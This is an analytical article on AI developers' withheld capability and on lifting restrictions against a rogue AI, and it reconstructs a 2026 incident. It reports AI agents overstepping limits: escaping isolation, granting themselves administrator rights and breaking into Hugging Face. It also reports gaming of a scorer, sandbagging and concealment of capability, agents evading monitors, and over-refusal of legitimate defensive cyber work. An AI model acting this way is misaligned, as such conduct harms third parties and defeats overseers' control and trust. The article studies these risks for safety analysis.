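# Capability held in reserve by cautious AI developers, and lifting safety restrictions when a rogue AI appears

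## Why a cautious AI developer might hold capability back

Companies that build advanced AI systems limit what those systems do. A model that can write working attack code may refuse to write it, and a company may withhold its strongest model from most customers until it trusts the model's behaviour. If a dangerous AI system appears, perhaps because someone else was less careful, these limits may put the careful developer at a disadvantage. One reply is that the disadvantage may be temporary, because the developer holds the withheld abilities in reserve and could release them when the danger arrives.

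### Rogue AI, restrictions and the incumbent

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside its developers' and users' control in ways that threaten serious harm. The nearest official term is "loss of control", which a United Nations scientific panel on AI used in September 2026 for the point at which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or stop an autonomous system (Hindustan Times, 2026, *'Significant loss of control'*). Neither term implies malice. An AI that hacks a company to get a better score on a test has gone rogue, whereas one that does so on a criminal's instructions is being misused.

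The incumbent is the developer that leads in capability and resources and limits itself for safety, or that developer's AI systems. A restriction is any safety limit a developer places on what an AI system will do, may access or may become.

Most of the restrictions that ordinary users run into are misuse safeguards, which guard against people who would use AI to cause harm. For hacking, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) lists controls on training data, model outputs and access. Providers also use AI systems to spot and block accounts linked to known malicious actors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Misalignment safeguards guard against the AI itself, which may not reliably do what its developers intend. Examples include a sealed test environment, a rule that a person must approve each consequential action, and a decision not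 to train a stronger model yet. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) borrows the term "capability restraint" for the power to stop, inhibit and steer AI development. It argues that this power matters because a test showing that a model has become dangerous is of little use to a developer who cannot then stop.

Restrictions hinder legitimate work even when there is no emergency. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that safety-trained models refused legitimate cyber defence requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" at 2.72 times the rate of neutrally worded ones, whatever the defensive context. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (closing off weaknesses in a computer's set-up) and 34.3% of requests for malware analysis. They refused more often when users explained that they had authorisation. Attackers who use models without safeguards do not face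 these refusals. The figures come from restricted models, so they give little information about what a developer's own staff could do with an unrestricted version. Outside defenders, however, depend on the models available to them. In July 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, safeguards on commercial models blocked some of the defenders' analysis.

A developer can also lose its lead while holding capability back. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) acknowledges that developers gain time by limiting access, but cites an evaluation that the UK AI Security Institute published on 30 April 2026. In that evaluation, a second developer's model scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, and completed the same 32-step simulation in 2 of 10 attempts.

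In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that declining to build AI may hand the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. He wants democracies to keep as large a lead as they can so that they have room to slow down. TechRadar (2026) quoted this passage in *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. A column in The New Indian Express (2026), *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, describes a risk in this strategy, using a two-player race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, which the modellers call Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to take advantage.

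### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), sets out the usual starting point for judging how much restraint should matter to a leader with far more computers, money and people than any rogue AI.

The name comes from a proof in game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who owns it. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move, ignore it, and follow the same method. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so no such method exists.

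Christiano's version concerns influence over the long-run future. An unaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. He assumes that whatever strategy such an AI might use to gain influence, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that would gain them about as much "flexible influence", meaning resources and positions that can serve many different ends. The humans would have their own aligned AI, which tries to do what they want. If aligned AIs run on 99 of every 100 computers and can copy any move the unaligned ones make, the unaligned ones should end up with roughly a hundredth of the influence, since their share depends on their resources and ruthlessness gives them no special advantage.

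The argument assumes that an aligned AI can copy a rogue AI's strategy, but safety restrictions forbid copying certain moves. A rogue AI may run on stolen machines and act in milliseconds without asking anybody. An aligned AI that must stay on its developer's servers and wait for a person's approval has no comparable strategy, however many computers it has. In the discussion beneath his essay, Christiano described the assumption as something to assume for the sake of argument and named ways it could fail. For instance, people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it looked like a good idea at the time.

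In the same discussion, Wei Dai raised a more basic problem than banned actions. He argued that an AI that respects its users' current wishes will also respect their mistakes, and that people commonly fail to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. He saw a fundamental tension between this deference and long-term success. Christiano answered that he had broader wishes in mind, such as "make me money" while keeping the user in control of the company, and that the AI would know as much as its unaligned rivals about which resources are useful. They did not settle the question. If Dai is right, an incumbent could remove all of its AI's refusals and still fall short, because the AI would still defer to people who cannot follow the contest.

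*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models this handicap formally. AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share *x* of its resources to humans and keeps 1 − *x*. A misaligned variant leaves them nothing, but humans confiscate a fraction σ of its resources, so it keeps 1 − σ. The aligned population maintains its relative size only if σ is at least as large as *x*. In an invented example, aligned AIs give up 20% and sanctions take 5%. The misaligned variant then gains on the aligned one by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, in each round of growth, which erases a hundredfold head start in 27 rounds. The model assumes steady sanctions, whereas a reserve is a sanction that the incumbent holds back and then applies all at once, so its effect would depend heavily on how many rounds had already passed.

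### Who thinks restraint loses

The main statement of the pessimistic view is a 2022 essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) Seth Herd, who reaches similar conclusions, writes in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that Byrnes's essay focuses on fully vicious attacks by misaligned AGI in the near term, before society has hardened its networks, and centrally on the triggering of a full nuclear exchange. This matters for a reserve because Christiano describes a contest for influence, in which the larger side can expect the larger share. An attacker willing to settle for destruction does not need a share of influence, and a defender cannot counter a nuclear war by copying the attacker's strategy.

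In *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, Byrnes separates "helper AIs", which do what a human supervisor has in mind, from autonomous AIs, which act on their own judgement. He is strongly pessimistic that humans with helpers could defend themselves against a ruthless autonomous AGI, and calls this probably his biggest single reason for rejecting the helper vision, though he adds that he is no expert and that reasonable people disagree. Part of his reasoning is that people who let their AIs make fast decisions for reasons nobody can follow will outcompete people who don't. He also criticizes optimists for picturing AIs under very close human supervision when asked about safety, but AIs working at machine speed and scale when asked whether they could compete, since such close supervision may not be compatible with that speed and scale.

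Byrnes is less gloomy about a world in which the good AIs are autonomous too, since they could then invent technology, copy themselves and improve themselves without waiting for people. This supports the idea that releasing a restrained AI would help a great deal. But on his account, releasing it means giving it autonomy, which developers restrict because they do not yet trust the AI.

Herd expects that even if every AGI faithfully obeys its owner, whoever attacks first will win, by hiding, improving their AGI in secret and striking once it is strong enough. He thinks more ethical owners will hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the worst owner will move first. One commenter objected that if a first strike can win, a well-meaning leader could also use one to stop dangerous AGIs from being built, and if it can't, there is less to fear. Herd accepted that the capabilities are the same but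 replied that decent people are less likely to use them. He allows that a handful of AGIs controlled by a few governments might coexist for a time, much as nuclear powers have.

The law could also hold back a willing defender. According to a passage on the Effective Altruism Forum page of *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025), the people who control a defensive AI must obey the law and would be liable if they did not. The passage concludes that the "good AI" that the computer scientist Yann LeCun expects to stop the bad one may not be allowed to do so.

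### Who thinks resources outweigh it

LeCun's view and Christiano's assumption are the plainest statements of the optimistic side. Joseph Carlsmith (2022) gives a more careful reason for hope in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He argues that whether an AI's bid for power succeeds depends on the opposition it meets as well as its own capability, and that by the time such an AI exists, the world will probably have much better tools for detecting and constraining it, including other AI systems. Several of the systems he mentions are narrow or short-sighted by design, so he does not assume that the defenders need as much freedom as the attacker.

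The first rogue AIs may also be weak. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* gives several reasons why an AI might act before it can win: it may expect its developer to replace it within months and prefer a poor chance to none, it may overestimate its abilities, or it may want something well short of world takeover. An incumbent with a large lead could show considerable restraint against such an opponent. Neither side has much evidence from real contests, and they disagree mainly about how capable the rogue AI will be when it acts and whether attack is easier than defence.

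### The reserve argument in six premises

According to the reserve argument, restrictions are a temporary handicap, and an incumbent can stay restrained and still win if all of the following conditions hold.

1. **The incumbent has real unused capability.** Something useful against the rogue AI sits behind a restriction, and the incumbent can release it by its own decision. "What counts as a capability reserve" tests this.
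2. **The incumbent recognises the threat in time.** Ritika Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. "How to tell that an emergency is real" takes this up.
3. **The incumbent can release the capability in time.** The relevant quantity is mobilisation time, which runs from the first sign of a rogue AI to the released capability working against it. See "How quickly restricted capability can be put to use".
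4. **The release does not create a danger as large as the one it meets.** See "Whether lifting restrictions recreates the danger they guard against".
5. **Someone with legitimate authority decides.** See "Who may authorise the lifting of restrictions".
6. **The incumbent can restore the restrictions afterwards.** See "Rules for lowering safeguards and for restoring them".

If any of the first three fails, the rogue AI may win. If only the last three are in doubt, the incumbent may well win and leave behind a second uncontrolled AI, a seizure of power, or an emergency that never ends. The list leaves out how rivals act once they know a reserve exists, because that question arises before any emergency. The section "How a reserve affects rivals before it is used" covers it.

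A developer can choose to release capability it has held back only if it knows the capability exists. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models an AI that may be halted if evaluators find it highly capable. Let *V* be the value to the AI of continuing to run and η the chance that evaluators catch it concealing its ability. If concealment itself lowers the AI's payoff by less than (1 − η)*V*, every highly capable AI in the model conceals its ability, whether or not it is aligned. A developer in that position does not know how much capability it has.

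### A worked example

Suppose an established AI developer has a thousand times the computing power of an AI agent that escapes from a smaller company. If the agent copies itself onto poorly guarded machines and doubles its computing power every week, it would match the developer after about ten weeks, since ten doublings are a 1,024-fold increase. The developer's best model is very good at finding and fixing software flaws, but its public version refuses most such work, and its internal version needs a person's approval for every action outside the developer's own network.

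In the second week a hosting firm notices odd traffic that looks like an ordinary criminal botnet. The incumbent takes two more weeks to find out that no human is directing it (premise 2). By then the agent has sixteen times the computing power it started with. The incumbent's margin has fallen from a thousandfold to about sixtyfold, which is still ample if the model can do more than its public version shows (premise 1).

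Lifting the refusals for a few trusted defenders might take an afternoon. Giving the model access to the affected machines would take longer, because they belong to hundreds of owners in dozens of countries, and every week of negotiation halves the margin again (premise 3). Somebody proposes bypassing the owners by turning the model into a hunter/killer AI, a tool that would spread through computer systems by itself to find and remove the rogue. It would run copies of a powerful model on other people's machines with no person approving each step, and if the model had a flaw that its developers missed, there would be two escaped systems (premise 4). The incumbent's chief executive can order this, but it is unclear whether she has any right to do so on a hospital's servers in another country, or whether her own government could give her that right (premise 5).

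Suppose it works, and by the eighth week nobody can find a running copy of the agent. A single copy on a disconnected disk could still start it all again, and no search can rule one out. Some of the incumbent's staff want the approvals restored that day, while others want to keep the hunter running until they are sure no copy remains, which would mean running it forever (premise 6).

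## What counts as a capability reserve

The first premise of the reserve argument is that the incumbent has a capability reserve, meaning capability that it withholds but could release by its own decision. An ability that nobody has built yet does not count. Neither does an ability already in use. If a company's security team runs its strongest model every day, releasing that model adds nothing to the team's strength. Help that requires someone else's consent, such as access to another company's servers, does not count either.

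The size of a reserve is how much better defenders would do a particular job without the restriction, so it can be large for one job and close to nothing for another. It also depends on who the defenders are, since a developer's own staff may already have capabilities that a hospital's security team lacks. Whatever prevents a capability from being used largely determines what the developer must do to release it and how much the developer can know about it beforehand.

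| What stands in the way | What release takes | What the incumbent knows about the size |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Loosening the filters for chosen users, or giving them a version that refuses less | A fair amount, from tests with safeguards off |
| Missing tools, network access or autonomy | Granting permissions, and often getting consent from whoever owns the machines | Little, because most tests take place in closed environments |
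| Weak prompting, poor tooling or no specialised training | Finding out what brings the ability out | Little until it has tried |
| Customers who are using the computing power | Cutting or slowing customer service | The number of chips, though not what they would achieve |
| Training that never took place | Doing the training, then testing the result | Only a forecast |

### Trained abilities behind refusals and classifiers

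Anthropic has sold one model as two products since June 2026. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for general use and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with safeguards lifted in some areas for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Version 5.1 followed on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that release, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable therefore has the same hacking ability as Mythos, but a filter blocks it.

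The filter has two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to hacking. A second AI model, the classifier, then uses the probe's result and its own to determine whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request. Every hacking test Anthropic ran consistently triggered the classifiers, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 is about as good at such tasks as Opus 4.8 and published no separate scores for it. For an ordinary customer, the reserve is roughly the gap in hacking ability between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.1.

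Anthropic releases this ability without new training, by adjusting the safeguards for customers it has vetted. Its *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since 6 October 2026. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests and exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a flaw). Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

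Anthropic has measured how much capability one of these steps releases in another of its models, Opus 5.5. ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* reports that safeguards at the defence tier intervened at some point in 46 of 50 attempts at offensive tasks. At the red-team tier they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The other 16 attempts failed for other reasons, so about a third of the apparent reserve was missing even here. No independent auditor has checked these figures.

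Some abilities stay blocked in every tier. Anthropic prohibits all approved users from mass destruction of data or devices and from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working. A defender's attempt to wipe a rogue AI from thousands of machines, or to swamp the servers it runs on, might well fall under these bans. The reserved abilities most useful against a spreading AI could therefore be ones that no existing programme releases and no customer has practised using.

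OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra with classifiers and with refusals trained into the model's weights, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In the company's tests of attempts to trick a model into forbidden hacking help, described there, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At launch in September, the public version allowed defensive work such as secure code review but blocked exploit creation, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Vetted security teams can do more through Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme. Its Blue tier gives approved defenders general-purpose models with safeguards suited to authorised defensive work, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*. Its Red tier offers models specially trained for security research, according to Engadget's *OpenAI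 gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

A developer can turn off a classifier, but trained refusals are part of the model's weights. To release the capabilities those refusals block, the developer needs a version of the model with weaker refusals, which it must either have ready or train during the emergency. Anthropic makes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards while training its models, so it may have one ready.

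The capability that safeguards withhold also depends on the task. In one test, Anthropic gave its models roughly 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects and asked them to find a flaw and build an attack on it. Mythos 5.1 took control of the program on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Claude Opus 5, a model on general sale. The two models found flaws at nearly the same rate, in 78.7% of trials for Mythos 5.1 and 79.4% for Opus 5, so the extra ability is in exploiting flaws. Defenders need some of that ability, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is dangerous, but a team that mainly wants to find and fix flaws would gain much less from it.

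Both companies have released more of this reserve since October. On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research, and offered it first to selected Daybreak Red customers. On 9 November Anthropic replaced version 5.1 with version 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that by 1 December vetted security teams in the US public sector could use Mythos 5.2 on a government cloud. These releases help defenders before any emergency, but they also leave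 less capability to release during one.

Early users have shown that the withheld ability is real. One analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen used an earlier Mythos model to review eight live systems in 12 days, work that the firm says used to take a larger team several months. Organisations in Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, though unwire.hk notes that Anthropic has not published how severe they were or how many have been fixed. In October Anthropic (2026) conceded that this work had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The company expects people to become the bottleneck because they must verify each finding and approve each repair. If defenders already lack enough people to check the model's findings, a less restricted model would add to their backlog.

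### Tools, network access and autonomy

A model that refuses nothing may still be unable to act because it has no internet connection, no passwords or no permission to proceed without human approval. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI added isolation and network controls to its training systems, along with monitors that stop activity that looks unauthorised. When a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the user may have to review the action before the model continues.

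OpenAI could lift controls like these on its own systems whenever it chose, so the capability they restrict counts as a reserve. An incumbent's ability to search the whole internet for a rogue AI does not count, because the search would require consent that the incumbent does not have.

Letting a model act autonomously adds more capability if the model can work well without human input. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk, where models still need human input to complete large operations, though it says the model is getting closer to the upper tier. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical", meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Going by the companies' own ratings, autonomy would add more capability to Astra than to Mythos 5.1, but the comparison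 is loose because the companies use different criteria.

Tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, give a further reason for doubt. According to the system card for Mythos 5.1, METR found the model especially strong where success is easy to measure and feedback is plentiful, but below expert level on tasks that need judgement, and likely unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR was testing AI research, so its results may not carry over to security. Still, hunting a hidden AI across unfamiliar networks looks more like the work the model did badly, because the hunter would get little feedback on whether it was getting closer.

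An incumbent cannot easily find out how well its model would do on outside networks, because it keeps the model off them for safety. Some tests also leave out defences that a real target would have. In Anthropic's test on the browser Firefox, the model attacked the browser's code engine without the sandbox that protects users. OpenAI's experts did test Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke both, which is better evidence. OpenAI also has evidence from live networks in the Hugging Face attack. The attack suggests considerable unused ability, but it was an accident, and nobody was trying to steer the agents towards a target.

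### Abilities that appear only after more work

Researchers call the work of bringing out what a model can do "elicitation". A developer's test result measures the model with one set of prompts, tools and settings, and a different set may give a different result.

ExploitBench, a public test of attack-writing, provides a small example. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and awards up to 16 flags for progress from causing a crash to running any code the attacker likes. Mythos 5.1 captured 11.80 flags on average in a single uninterrupted attempt. When Anthropic had the test software send a message to keep trying whenever the model stopped early, the average rose about 7%, to 12.61. Changing a setting can make a larger difference. In a test of whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitoring AI noticing, Mythos 5.1 succeeded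 22% of the time with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on.

Specialised training can add abilities that lifting a model's restrictions does not. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. On ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit specified flaws, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, while Android Central gives 42.4% for Astra. If OpenAI ran both tests under the same conditions, testing Astra without its refusals would have understated the ability OpenAI could attain by about six percentage points. Both scores are OpenAI's own and have had little outside verification so far.

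It is debatable whether an ability of this sort belongs to the reserve before anyone has brought it out, since its developer may not know it exists. The most sensible rule is to count it only if the developer knows a method for producing it. OpenAI had already trained a security version of GPT-5.6 Sol before it did the same with Astra, so in September 2026 it could reasonably have counted a security version of Astra as something it could produce, with some uncertainty about how good it would be. An incumbent should not plan on gains that depend on ideas nobody has had yet.

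Tests can also overstate what a model could do in an emergency. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that Astra may have seen the answers during training. OpenAI then built a new set of 20 more recent flaws, on which Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Any test built from published flaws raises the same doubt, and flaws in a rogue AI's own software would not be published. Results also depend on which test is used. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. But Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) points to a footnote in which Anthropic rates Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 roughly level on its other evaluations. An incumbent that looked only at the headline test would overestimate what it gains by deploying Mythos.

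A measurement could also be too low because the model is deliberately hiding its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring found no cases of it in Mythos 5.1, although the company rates the model among the best it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which also covers unreleased models, lists as a limitation the possibility that the company's models have stronger covert abilities than it believes. The problem may be growing, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Sandbagging would make the true reserve larger than the measured one, but an incumbent could not count on a model that had hidden its abilities to use them as directed.

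### Computing power that serves customers

A large developer uses many chips to run its models for paying customers. In an emergency, it could cut those customers off and use the chips to search for flaws, analyse logs or watch networks. The chips fit the definition of a reserve, since the developer could use them this way and chooses not to, but the choice has nothing to do with safety. A reckless developer of the same size could do the same. Computing power therefore helps an incumbent because of its size, and doesn't replace any of the abilities it lacks because of its restraint.

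The developer knows how many chips it has but is uncertain what they would achieve. Extra copies of a model speed up work that divides into independent pieces. Mediasat reports that about a thousand Fable 5.2 agents rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in computer-checkable form in 30 hours, whereas an earlier research version of Claude took 11 days. Some of the difference comes from the better model, so the figures do not show how much the number of agents contributed. Searching millions of lines of code also divides well, but waiting for a hidden AI to reveal itself or persuading a hosting company to hand over its records does not.

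Computing power may not be the main constraint on finding flaws. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 potential flaws it covered, according to TechCrunch's reporting in The Vanguard USA. OpenAI sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, which people then had to judge. The company also told reporters that it now spends a significant amount of its best computing power on finding and patching flaws in open-source software, so some of this reserve is already in use.

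### Abilities never developed

OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, including some of Astra's. OpenAI says it held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer, restarted its large frontier run on 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. A developer might also forbid its models to do certain kinds of AI research, so that they do not improve their successors without supervision. In both cases the developer would be stronger without the restriction.

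The missing strength can reasonably be called a reserve. The incumbent has the chips, data and method to resume training whenever it likes, and it can forecast the result from past runs. For example, Mythos 5.1's gain on Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmarks, matched the long-term trend. A developer with such a record can be fairly confident that its next model will be better than its last.

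The forecast is only about the average, though. The same index jumped with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic now regards that jump as a one-time event that did not change the pace afterwards. A trend that misses jumps in overall ability is a poor guide to whether the next model will have the particular skill an emergency requires. The developer also has nothing to test, practise with or give to a defender until training is done. In the worked example, the escaped agent matches the incumbent after about ten weeks, so a model that needs four months of training and testing would be ready too late to help.

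For these reasons, abilities that were never developed are better treated as a possibility than as a reserve. They resemble what nuclear strategists call latency, the ability to build a weapon one has not built. If a training run stopped halfway, the developer normally has a saved copy of the partly trained model. Whatever that copy can already do counts as a reserve, but abilities the rest of the run would have added do not.

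### Internal, shelved and open models

An unreleased model that a company uses only internally is a reserve for some purposes. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi cites METR's estimate that AI speeds up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. The estimate concerns Model 4, an unreleased successor to Model 3, of which Mythos 5.2 is a variant. Model 4 is a reserve for a hospital or power company without access to it, but not for Anthropic's own research, where it is already in use. If thezvi is right that the two models are reasonably close in ability, that reserve is small. The post also reports that METR tested an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. If Anthropic kept that version, it may have some ability in reserve that its current product lacks.

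GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The model meets the definition because it exists and OpenAI could run it. But an ability is useful against a rogue AI only if the developer can direct it, and OpenAI could not be sure of directing this model. The reserve is therefore smaller than the model's test scores suggest, and how much smaller depends on how often the model exceeds its scope and what it does then. Misuse safeguards do not raise this difficulty in the same way, because a developer can lift them for trusted users. Mythos 5.1 will do tasks for vetted defenders that Fable 5.1 refuses to do for the public, but restricting GPT-6.1 Astra to trusted users would not make it stay within its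 scope.

An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, is not a reserve, because its developer no longer withholds anything and users can remove the safeguards. Such models still affect the size of other developers' reserves, since attackers have them too. According to TechCrunch's reporting in The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails.

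A reserve can become outdated because freely available models improve. In June 2026, Anthropic expected hacking ability at the level of Mythos Preview to become more common within six to 12 months, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. If an incumbent released such a model in mid-2027, defenders might only match attackers who already had one.

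## How quickly restricted capability can be put to use

A reserve helps against a rogue AI only if it reaches the defenders before the rogue has done its damage or grown too strong to stop. Mobilisation time starts at the first sign of a rogue AI and has five stages. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong (detection), then work out that an AI system is behind it and ideally whose it is (attribution). Whoever controls the restriction has to choose to lift it (decision). Engineers then change a filter, grant a permission or finish a training run (technical release), and the defenders connect the capability to their data and start getting useful results (integration).

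Defenders can sometimes skip a stage. A company can shut an intruder out of its network without knowing who sent it, and a team that already has unrestricted access doesn't have to wait for a decision. The most clearly dated evidence on the stages comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could hack. In ExploitGym, a model proves that it has exploited a flaw by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that, to find the limits of the models' ability, it ran them with reduced cyber refusals and without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking work. An internal research model did most of what followed, though GPT-5.6 Sol took part. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be highly persistent and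 never meant to release it. Neither model had direct internet access, and they could install software only through Artifactory, a program on OpenAI's own network that fetched packages for them.

Agents had been misusing Artifactory for weeks, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August. In May, agents stuck on tasks with missing files began leaving notes there for one another, and on 26 May they tricked the program into contacting the internet for them. An internal team noticed some of this around then. On 26 June, agents gave themselves administrator rights. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the hole it knew about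 and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated the agents' behaviour, working on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, because nobody could exploit the flaw in question. Within hours they worked out how to compute the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

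According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. Hugging Face's investigators had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues' account is probably more accurate because they had the agents' own written reasoning. The attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check.

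The break-in took place mostly over a weekend. On Friday 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. At 04:35 UTC on Saturday, agents uploaded a specially built dataset, which three minutes later caused a Hugging Face server to return its own secrets. By 16:07 they were running commands on a Hugging Face server, where they installed a script that checked for new instructions every five seconds. In under 13 hours the agents went from controlling a single container (an isolated program environment) to having administrator-level access across several clusters of servers. They ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

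Hugging Face cut off the OpenAI agents' access on Monday 13 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. The agents spent roughly two and a half days of that period inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, by the company's count, reported in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*.

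The defenders had some luck. A large share of the agents' runs ended together early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and nobody outside OpenAI knows why. The agents were also fairly restrained, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's success is therefore weak evidence about how defenders would do against an AI that kept up its attack or meant to cause damage.

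### How the safeguards locked out the defenders

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone knew where the agents had come from. According to the disclosure, the company first noticed the attack through a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. Its staff then wanted AI agents to go through the full log of the attacker's actions, more than 17,000 events, and work out what the attacker had touched.

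Hugging Face's team first tried leading models sold through commercial APIs. The work required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says the team then did in hours what would usually take days.

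That comparison is the company's own estimate, and its disclosure gives no timings for the analysis, the refusals or the switch. It also concerns reconstructing the attack, not stopping it. Hugging Face may have closed the holes about as quickly without the analysis, but it could not be sure it had locked the agents out until it knew which credentials they had taken.

A week after Hugging Face cut the agents off, OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the breach. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later its monitoring flagged odd activity in Artifactory, where the agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two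 of them because of the attack. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned of its responsibility.

### Which reserve existed, and why nobody released it

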